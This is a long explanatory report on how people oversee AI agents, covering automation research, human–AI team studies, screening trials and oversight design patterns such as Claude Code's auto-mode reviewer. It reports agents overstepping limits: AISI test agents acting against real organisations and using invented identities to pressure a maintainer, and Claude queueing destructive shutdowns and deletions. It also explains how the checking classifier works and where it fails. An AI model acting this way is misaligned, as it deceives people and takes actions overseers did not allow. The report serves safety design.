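People sometimes stop a capable AI agent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters had been deliberately switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action towards real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world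 harm.

The maintainer was reviewing a whole contribution to a project they knew, from a stranger they had no particular reason to trust, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study saw a single command from a tool that had probably behaved well all session. These differences may explain why the maintainer caught the problem, though one case can't prove it.

It was also a near miss. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin of safety depended "on human vigilance" rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

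AISI's own staff needed an alarm before they could act. The behaviour started on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. On 28 July, security software detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began to investigate within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. They responded well once they had a specific warning, which is roughly the division of labour that Bainbridge recommended.

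### What helps people notice errors

People can take each decision seriously only if they have few enough to make. An automated check can help by reducing the number of actions they review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. The earlier version of Anthropic's check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, it would stop about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 actions would have more time for each one, and more reason to look closely, because about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

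The check would still let about two dangerous actions through, so a person may need to approve every action of the most harmful kinds. Approving the overall plan isn't enough, because the plan doesn't show errors the system makes later when carrying it out.

A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system under review. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, draws this lesson from the AISI case, where the agent tried to manufacture a convincing argument for approval. An agent's summary may leave out what went wrong, so a reviewer could look at the record of its actions, run a separate test, or write down what they expect to see before reading the summary. The last option also helps against automation bias, because the reviewer has to form an opinion first.

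The time people need depends on whether they are already following the work. A reviewer who has just approved the previous stage may need a minute, while someone new to the task may need the half hour that Bainbridge's operators took. Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic if a failure could unfold in seconds, and that nobody should build the system if a reliable automatic response was impossible and the harm from failure was unacceptable.

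People need to practice doing the work as well as reviewing it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. Bainbridge also wrote that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors might avoid this loss of trust if reviewers know about the practice in advance and learn immediately afterwards which errors were planted. The system would be no less reliable, and reviewers would have a reason to expect that the next request could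 be bad.

Training people to step in is hardest to justify for the systems that seem to need it least. When people often have to step in, they get plenty of practice through their normal work. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

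## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

Training people to catch an AI system's mistakes makes sense only if the person and the system then do better together than the system alone. Researchers often test whether people do better with AI than without it, which is easier to achieve. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call a gain over the person alone "human augmentation" and a gain over both the person and the AI "human–AI synergy".

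Suppose a doctor reads 80% of X-rays correctly, the software reads 90% correctly, and the doctor reads 85% correctly with the software's help. This is augmentation, because the software improves the doctor's accuracy, but it isn't synergy, because the hospital would make fewer mistakes using the software alone. Augmentation is the more useful standard when a person has to make the decision for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Otherwise the right standard is synergy, because an organisation could use whichever of the two does better alone.

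### Where a gain over both comes from

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each say whether 100 X-rays show pneumonia.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 25 X-rays. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would get 95 right, while tossing a coin would get 82 or 83, which is worse than following the AI every time. To beat the AI's 85, the doctor has to pick the right answer in at least 16 of the 25 disagreements. With 20 correct picks, the pair gets 90 right. For example, the doctor might correct 8 of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrule it 3 times.

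Choosing well between the doctor's answer and the AI's doesn't help if both make the same mistakes. If the doctor were wrong on all 15 X-rays that the AI gets wrong, plus 5 others, no way of choosing between them could get more than 85 of the 100 right. To do better together than either does alone, they must make different mistakes, and someone must be able to tell which of them to trust in each case.

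Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much this second ability matters. People did several tasks with the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

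The National Academies committee likewise thought that human–AI teams would outperform their members only if people could understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time.

Voting can improve accuracy without anyone having to judge whom to trust. Suppose three doctors each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. An AI system can be a useful extra voter because it tends to make different mistakes from people. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only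 AI models. However, voting requires several opinions on every case, and there may not be time to collect them in an emergency.

### What the averages show

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect as the difference between two average scores, divided by how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, so a typical result with AI was better than roughly 74% of results without it. But people with AI did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The table shows how this second comparison varied.

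| Experiments | Effect compared with the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although results were significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues think this may be because creative work includes routine parts, such as filling in the details of a picture, that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

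Comparing a team with the better of the person or the AI alone is slightly unfair to the team, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be a little inflated by chance. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI system can't do alone, where teamwork might help most. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the loss of 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. AI agents find the studies, extract the results and update the averages as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The intervals for this shortfall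 and the earlier one of 0.23 overlap, so the figures don't show that teams have got worse, but there is no sign of improvement either.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, include a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person was needed. Teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though these experiments may also have differed in other ways.

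The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind today's best. The agents may also have misread some studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI agent checked a larger sample.

### When the work changes partway through

An average over many tasks doesn't show what happens when one task suddenly gets harder. Experiments on adaptive automation give some evidence of this. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had 16 young adults run five-minute simulated military missions. Each person identified targets from an uncrewed aircraft, steered a ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio calls, and watched a map for icons that moved. They had six seconds to identify each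 target before it disappeared.

In the manual missions, people did everything themselves. Halfway through the static missions, software took over identifying targets. In the adaptive missions, it took over at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the missions.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
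|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as rated by participants out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The software clearly helped by taking over one job, which left people with more attention for the map. The evidence that adapting helped is much weaker than it looks, because the software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, giving people almost the same help at the same moment as in the static missions. Leaving it off in four missions seems unlikely to have raised the share of changes noticed by 15 percentage points, so the cause of the extra gain is unclear.

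*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies, in settings relevant to industry, of automation that could take on more or less of the work. On the same scale as the other meta-analyses, performance improved by about 0.35 and safety by about 0.30, while workload fell by about 0.50. The safety measures were mostly laboratory ones, such as noticing a critical event, because few studies could count accidents. The gains were largest in fast, high-risk work such as flying drones, and some studies found no benefit when the work was easy.

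Adaptive automation helped most when triggered by the operator's state, such as a high workload, followed by events such as a fault. Switching when performance dropped, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, gave the smallest and least consistent gains, possibly because people worried about being "taken over" when they faltered. Johnson's averages are approximate and include comparisons with purely manual work, which make adaptive automation look better.

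### When switching does harm

Each change in automation also takes attention, because the operator has to notice it and work out what to do now. Reinerman-Jones, Taylor and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge*, found that switching hurt performance when the task was demanding and helped when it was easy. This complicates William Rouse's rule that machines should take on more as people become overloaded, because the switch then distracts people when they are least able to cope with it.

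A change also has to last long enough to be worth the disruption. If a switch takes 20 seconds of an operator's attention and the help then saves 5 seconds a minute, the operator gains time only if the help lasts more than four minutes. Switching before the rush starts would avoid much of this problem, but the system would have to predict the rush.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions that the research can't explain. It usually reduces workload compared with manual work, but may increase it compared with static automation. The possible increase conflicts with the results of Parasuraman and colleagues, whose participants reported the lowest workload in the adaptive missions. Many of the studies that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed used simple computer simulations and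 people with little training.

### When the machine can't handle the case

The most useful tests for decisions about human oversight are those in which the software becomes unreliable. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which people flew a simulator while software monitored the engines. Some of them periodically took over the monitoring, and after handing it back they were about 66% better at noticing when the software failed. This supports Bainbridge's advice that operators should regularly do the work by hand. However, O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage such failures.

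Lorenz and colleagues tested students with fault-finding software that gave no help in 10% of trials. The students recovered better if the software had only been guiding their search than if it had been diagnosing the faults for them.

Software may also fail by giving a wrong answer instead of none. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested this with students who ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The students did better with automation overall, but when it made a wrong suggestion, they followed it about half the time. A team that does well in familiar conditions can therefore lose its advantage when conditions change, even if the person knows enough to do the job alone.

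### A breast-screening trial with 106,000 women

The strongest evidence that AI can help people in real work comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sent each scan to one or two radiologists, depending on how likely the scan was to show cancer, and helped them find suspicious areas.

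The table shows the main results, most of which come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The number of cancers found at screening comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
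|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found later, before or instead of the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had a larger share of its cancers caught, without more false alarms, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

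Finding more cancers isn't always better, because some would never have caused harm, so the number of cancers that screening missed also matters. The AI group had 12% fewer missed cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI method was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

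MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it. It can't show whether they also do better than AI alone, because no group of women had their scans read only by AI. It also can't separate the benefit of having two radiologists read the more suspicious scans from that of the AI's help in reading them. England is now starting a larger trial, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

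### Will people still add anything as AI improves?

Some results suggest that the human share of screening could shrink much further. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested AI alone on 115,973 cases from five UK screening services. For every 10,000 women, the AI found about 18 more cancers than the first person to read the scans, but would have called back about 100 more women for further tests. It also caught a larger share of cancers than the human readers did in their joint decisions.

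In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 past scans. If radiologists had read only the scans that the AI rated as high-risk, they would have had about 70% less reading to do and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The 2.7% doesn't account for any cancers that the AI would have found but the radiologists missed.

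The earlier example shows why a stronger AI system makes it harder for a person to contribute. The table keeps the doctor's skill at settling disagreements at 80% and changes only how often each party is right. All the numbers are invented.

| X-rays read correctly out of 100 | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| Stronger AI | 80 | 97 | 95 | 99 |
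| Unfamiliar cases | 70 | 60 | 77 | 85 |

With the stronger AI, the doctor and the AI disagree on 21 X-rays, and the AI is right about 19 of them. The doctor would have to decide at least 20 of the 21 correctly to improve on the AI. Most doctors would do better to accept the AI's answers, unless something other than their own disagreement could show them which few cases to review.

The doctor is valuable again when the cases are unfamiliar, because the AI is then right only 60% of the time. But the doctor has to notice the change. If the doctor still trusts the AI as much as before and settles only half of the disagreements correctly, the pair gets 65 right, which is worse than the doctor alone.

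People who expect the human contribution to disappear can therefore cite the large losses in experiments where the AI was stronger, and results such as DASH 3, in which software wrote far more valid battle plans than people did. If AI also becomes reliable in unfamiliar conditions, the last row of the table will apply to fewer and fewer situations.

Others expect human judgment to shift toward setting goals, supplying context, and handling cases where the answer is hard to verify. Screening is unusually easy to score, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows who was right. It is harder to verify whether an 88-year-old should have surgery for a slow-growing cancer, because the answer depends partly on what she wants from the years she has left. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates tasks such as reading scans from open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor pieces together a diagnosis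 and a treatment plan from scattered information. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in screening work, specifically breast screening and colonoscopy.

The human role in setting goals looks the most secure, because it doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI. A patient has a right to choose even if an AI system could predict her choice. Knowledge of context is a less lasting advantage. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug, but that advantage ends once someone tells the AI.

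Cases that are hard to verify are the most difficult to assign. If nobody can establish the right answer, nobody can show whether people or AI judge these cases better. The meta-analyses can't settle this either, because they include only experiments whose results researchers could score.

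## Which ways of sharing work between people and AI suit which conditions?

How much a person adds to an AI system depends partly on how the work is divided between them. A nurse might approve each dose that a pump proposes, set the day's limits in advance, or respond only when the pump prompts for a decision. Designers call a reusable arrangement like these a design pattern.

### What every pattern needs

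Some requirements apply to any group whose members depend on each other's actions. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, list four:

- The members agree to work together, and anyone who can't continue tells the others. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact.
- They can predict each other's actions.
- They can redirect each other when conditions change.
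- They maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

Common ground takes effort even among people. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff member had noticed it, and called to check. Klein and colleagues also warned that adapting to its user may make an agent harder to predict, which might discourage the user from adapting to it.

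*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) identifies two features that designers should build in from the start. Observability lets users see what a machine is doing and will do next, and directability lets them redirect it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) adds predictability, meaning that each side acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. In its method, all three work in both directions, so a machine may also need to observe and predict the person.

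Johnson and colleagues learned how much these features matter in a competition where 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose. Their team recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it, but this often failed. The robot couldn't verify its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance, but an operator who saw a problem could still only abort and record a new script. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

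In the competition, the team used 50 scripts over five attempts at the hose task. Half ran without intervention, and the operator recovered from all eight that failed. The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The win is weak evidence for the method, because the teams differed in many other ways. The history of the script is stronger evidence, because the same team kept failing with the same robot until the operator could see and change what it did.

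Johnson and colleagues also recommend going through a task step by step and asking who can do each step, how reliably, and who could help. Their operator could easily recognise the hose, but the robot had to keep its own balance because the network delay was at least half a second. One job may therefore need several ways of sharing the work.

### Approval of each action

The system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or refuse it. The person must see what the action will do, such as which records it will delete and whether anyone can restore them. The text of a command often doesn't show this.

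Requiring a person to approve each AI action suits actions that are rare, slow and hard to undo. It fails when requests are so frequent that they cause approval fatigue. It can also fail when each request shows too little of the wider situation. For example, a clerk might approve ten small payments to the same fraudster because each one looks ordinary.

Designers sometimes let an action go ahead after a countdown so that a busy person doesn't hold everything up. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a design for supervising uncrewed naval boats. The boats carry out routine manoeuvres themselves, though the operator can override them. A critical action goes ahead when the operator approves it or a visible countdown ends.

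The countdown moves the pattern from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale, because silence now counts as approval. This is reasonable if delay would do more harm than a mistake. If the action can't be undone, the system should usually not act without explicit approval.

van Tuijn and colleagues also warn of mode confusion, in which the operator loses track of who is in control. Their design displays the current mode and lets planners lock some critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during a mission. Only four naval experts evaluated the work, two for the first designs and two for the mixed one.

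### Approval of a plan

The system drafts a plan, a person edits and approves it, and the system carries it out. The person must see the goal, the main steps, the assumptions behind them, and what the system will leave alone.

Having people approve an AI's plan before it acts suits long tasks in which the most important choices come early and conditions are unlikely to change before the end. People seem to take plans seriously, since Claude Code's users reject them far more often than they reject single actions.

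Plan approval fails when conditions change after the person has agreed, or when the person and the system understand the plan differently. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a piece of software). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

A plan can state what would cancel the approval. For example, an agent might be allowed to move a database only if the latest backup is less than an hour old. Such conditions protect against changes people thought of, and a checkpoint partway through may reveal others.

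### Monitoring with the power to interrupt

In one arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. The person must see what the system is doing, what it will do next, and how close it is to its limits. Klein and colleagues describe automation that compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing without telling the crew. The flight seems normal until the automation can't compensate any further, and the crew has to take over late and unprepared. An alarm may not solve this, because an alarm with a fixed threshold often goes off too early or too late.

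Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a study of how people supervise agents in ordinary use, based on millions of interactions. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. They stepped in during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

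Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving actions to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

The study doesn't show how many mistakes the interruptions prevented. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which looks like oversight. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed.

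Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Claude itself classified the sessions to identify these reasons, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

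Anthropic found that when other companies' agents ran on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This is the opposite of the safety rule, which would have people do more as the work gets harder. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so the harm from less involvement may usually be small, but we can learn little from that average about the rare actions that matter most.

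Monitoring suits work that a person can follow and whose mistakes are slow to do harm or easy to undo. It fails when the person's attention fades or the damage is done before they can stop the system. The habits of Claude Code's users may be a poor guide to other fields. As Anthropic notes, people can test and compare software before they release it, whereas checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing it.

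### Remote advice on request

In one arrangement, the system works alone until it meets a specific difficulty, then asks a person elsewhere for help. An early example was a robot that the engineer Terrence Fong described in 2001. When the robot could not assess an obstacle reliably, it sent an image to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, such as whether it could drive through. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided by itself.

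The person answering the system's question must see the scene, what the system is unsure about, how long they have, and what the system will do if they don't answer. The question alone can mislead them. For example, someone who receives only a close-up and the question "Are these rocks?" might correctly answer no without noticing the ditch behind the objects.

Remote advice suits occasional, unrelated problems in places where the system can wait safely. It lets a small staff support a large fleet, as at Waymo. It fails if the system doesn't detect that it needs help, or if one event triggers requests from the whole fleet at once.

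### Delegation through prepared plays

People can make many of the decisions for a fast-moving situation before it begins. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed a system called Playbook, based on how sports teams prepare. They built a prototype for planning drone missions.

A play is a short name for a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Players who hear the name know what to attempt but are free to dodge, block and choose their timing.

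The supervisor calls a play, which takes very little time, and the system works out the details. A supervisor with more time can add instructions, such as a route to avoid, or review the full plan before it starts. How much judgment the supervisor adds can therefore depend on the time available.

The supervisor must see the initial plan, regular progress reports and any serious departure from what they expected. Miller takes this list from anaesthetists who supervise several colleagues at once. Calling a play establishes what should happen, which makes it easier to decide which events justify interrupting the supervisor.

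Plays suit fast situations that people have foreseen, especially when one person directs several machines. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports tests in which people played capture the flag by supervising up to eight simulated robots with plays, direct control or both. The laboratory results that Le Blanc and Oxstrand reviewed also favour delegating from a prepared list.

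This pattern fails when no play fits and someone calls the nearest one. It can also fail when a play relies on an unstated assumption. A football captain doesn't have to tell players to leave their guns at home, but a machine may lack that kind of background knowledge. The supervisor may also forget the machine's default behaviours. For example, many drones return to a set point if they lose radio contact, so one sent into a deep valley could turn back halfway. Miller recommends that the system warn the supervisor about such conflicts before it starts the play.

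In 2014 Miller thought machines were easier to trust than people in one respect, because no machine had yet deliberately misled its supervisor about following orders. It is harder to assume machines won't do this after incidents like the one in AISI's tests, where an agent used invented identities. Supervisors should therefore have some evidence of progress that doesn't come from the agent.

### Independent judgments compared afterwards

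The person and the system judge the same case independently, and any disagreement gets a closer look. The person must see the original evidence and should record an answer before seeing the system's, to avoid automation bias.

Suppose a doctor gets 10% of yes-or-no diagnoses wrong and an AI system gets 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 140 of every 1,000 cases and make the same mistake on 5. If the doctor also makes half of the AI's mistakes, they will have only 100 disagreements to resolve, because they will make the same mistake on 25 cases and miss those errors.

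This pattern suits important decisions that can wait, particularly in unfamiliar conditions. A disagreement between the person and the AI can reveal a problem even when both are confident. The pattern fails when both rely on the same faulty information, such as a mislabelled scan. It also requires a person to do the whole task, so it saves little time. Organisations can limit the extra work by using it only for a random sample and for the highest-stakes decisions.

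### An automated reviewer that escalates to a person

A second AI system can check the first one's actions and involve a person only when it finds a problem. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. According to Anthropic, it goes through the following steps:

1. **Screen what the agent reads.** A program scans web pages, files and command results for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent.
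2. **Let safe actions through.** The agent can read and search files without a further check, and do anything that the user's narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
3. **Allow edits inside the project.** The user can review these changes later.
4. **Classify everything else.** An AI model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each remaining action, with instructions to block it if in doubt.
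5. **Reconsider the blocked actions.** The model reasons about each one in more detail. It compares the action with more than 20 rules, looks for an exception, and considers whether the user authorised it.
6. **Always refuse some actions.** The model should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside site, for example. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
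7. **Let the agent try again.** The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.
8. **Bring the person back.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, it shuts down.

In Anthropic's tests, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would be a nuisance. The second look cut this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through.

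The model that checks the agent's actions receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, which makes it harder for text planted in them to influence it. But without those results, if the agent proposes to cancel job 123, the checking model can't tell whether that number came from a real search or the agent made it up.

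Agents can also pass work to other agents. The second agent treats the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so an unauthorised task could look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the work when an agent hands it over and again when the results come back.

The two limits in the last step apply to different situations. If wrong blocks were independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance that any three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked is about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps trying to do something it isn't allowed to do, or that the rules don't fit the task. The limit of 20 total blocks would interrupt even a well-behaved agent after about 5,000 actions on average.

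When a person comes back, they need to see what the agent was trying to do, which actions the reviewer blocked and why, and what has already changed. This pattern suits large numbers of routine actions with clear boundaries. It fails when the reviewer approves something dangerous, because the number of blocked actions doesn't rise, so nobody comes to look. Manual approval is also a weak fallback for a long session, especially if the user has been away for hours.

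### Preparing a person for a handover

In several of these patterns, the person may have to step in without having followed the work. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that the system hand over one decision early enough that the person doesn't have to take over the whole job in a hurry.

In their example, an imagined air traffic control system handles most of the traffic itself. Two aircraft are on course to pass closer than the 5-nautical-mile minimum. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them, SAS123, slightly to the right. But that would take it closer to the next controller's airspace than the rules allow, and the system has no authority to arrange an exception. Turning it left would be safe but would make its route longer.

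The design has four steps. The system detects that it needs help, then decides whether, when and how to ask. The controller reads the question and responds, and the system then carries out a solution that fits the response.

The wording of the system's question affects how much work the controller has to do. If it asked "Should I turn SAS123 left or right?", the controller would have to study the radar to find out why. A better approach would be to ask whether SAS123 may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the boundary than the rules allow, and to add that the system has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller would then only have to decide whether to ask their neighbour for permission.

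The system also chooses when to ask. Suppose SAS123 has to start turning by 10:10 and controllers always get at least two minutes to answer, so the question must appear by 10:08. The controller might set 10:00 as the earliest time, since wind and traffic could make an earlier question pointless. Between those times, the system looks for a quiet moment, perhaps by tracking the controller's eyes and use of the screen. If it doesn't find one, it turns the aircraft left without asking.

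It also turns left if the controller doesn't answer, which adds some distance but doesn't endanger anyone. Nylin and colleagues intend the design only for situations with a safe second-best option like this, and say that critical situations still need alarms and backup systems. They developed it with one scripted scenario and didn't test it with controllers. The advice to match a question to the person's job still seems useful, and designers could test it with little effort.

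An AI system can also offer to take over from a person. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, a preliminary flight-simulator study by Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), the software recommended when it should take control, and the person flying could accept or refuse. Average performance was 89% with these recommendations, 81% with an ordinary autopilot and 64% with no help. However, everyone flew the same mission under all three conditions, starting with no help and ending with the recommendations, so practice may explain part of the gain.

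### An outage from start to finish

In this invented example, an AI agent maintains the servers of an online shop, and an engineer is on call.

On a normal morning, the agent installs small updates and restarts programs that crash. An automated reviewer checks the riskier actions, and the engineer looks at a random sample at the end of the day. This much oversight is enough because the work is familiar and easy to undo.

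At 11:00 the agent is due to upgrade the customer database. The upgrade affects customer data, so the plan needs approval even though nothing has gone wrong. The engineer adds a condition that the agent must stop if more than 1% of test orders fail, then watches while it makes the switch.

At 14:00 a television advert doubles the number of visitors, and pages take more than two seconds to load. The company has a prepared play for this, called "add capacity", with a limit of 50 extra servers. The agent starts the play by itself and notifies the engineer, who monitors it.

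By 14:12 the new servers are running, but orders are getting slower. The play hasn't had its expected effect, so the situation is probably not the one people prepared for. This calls for more human judgment, even if the agent is confident. The agent stops making changes but continues to read logs, while the shop holds new orders in a queue. The engineer receives a short message with the symptoms, what the agent has tried, what is on hold, and how long the queue can safely grow.

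An agent that kept trying could make things much worse. Anthropic reports that Claude once tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups on the company's internal systems. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. Three blocks in a row would also bring the shop's engineer back, but relying on that would be risky because the first harmful command might get through.

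The engineer and the agent now diagnose the problem separately. The agent concludes that the database is overloaded and proposes switching to a backup, which would lose the last four minutes of orders. The engineer reads the error logs before opening the agent's diagnosis, and suspects that the payment company is responding slowly. They disagree, so the engineer runs a test order that skips payment. It goes through at normal speed, which supports the engineer's explanation. If the test had been slow, the check would have delayed the response by only a minute.

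At 14:25 the agent prepares to send payments through a second company, which charges higher fees. It asks the finance manager, who is at home, whether the shop may pay those fees for two hours. It adds that orders will stay in the queue if the manager doesn't answer by 14:35. This is remote advice on a question the manager can answer without knowing anything about servers.

The manager agrees. Changing the payment route could charge some customers twice, so the engineer approves each of the three actions and tries the change on ten orders first. Approval works well here because there are few requests and the engineer understands the problem.

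By 15:00 new orders are going through normally. The agent processes the queue in batches of 100 while the engineer watches. The next day it returns to routine maintenance under the automated reviewer, but changes to payments still need approval until it has handled the same failure on a test copy of the system. The team also adds a playbook entry for slow payment companies, so the next outage of this kind will need less improvisation.

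### Choosing a pattern

None of the seven patterns suits events that are fast, new and irreversible all at once. People then have to rely on limits they set beforehand and a safe default, or keep the system out of the situation.

| Pattern | Speed of events | Novelty | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Slow, with few requests | Familiar or new, if the person understands the case | Best for actions that nobody can undo |
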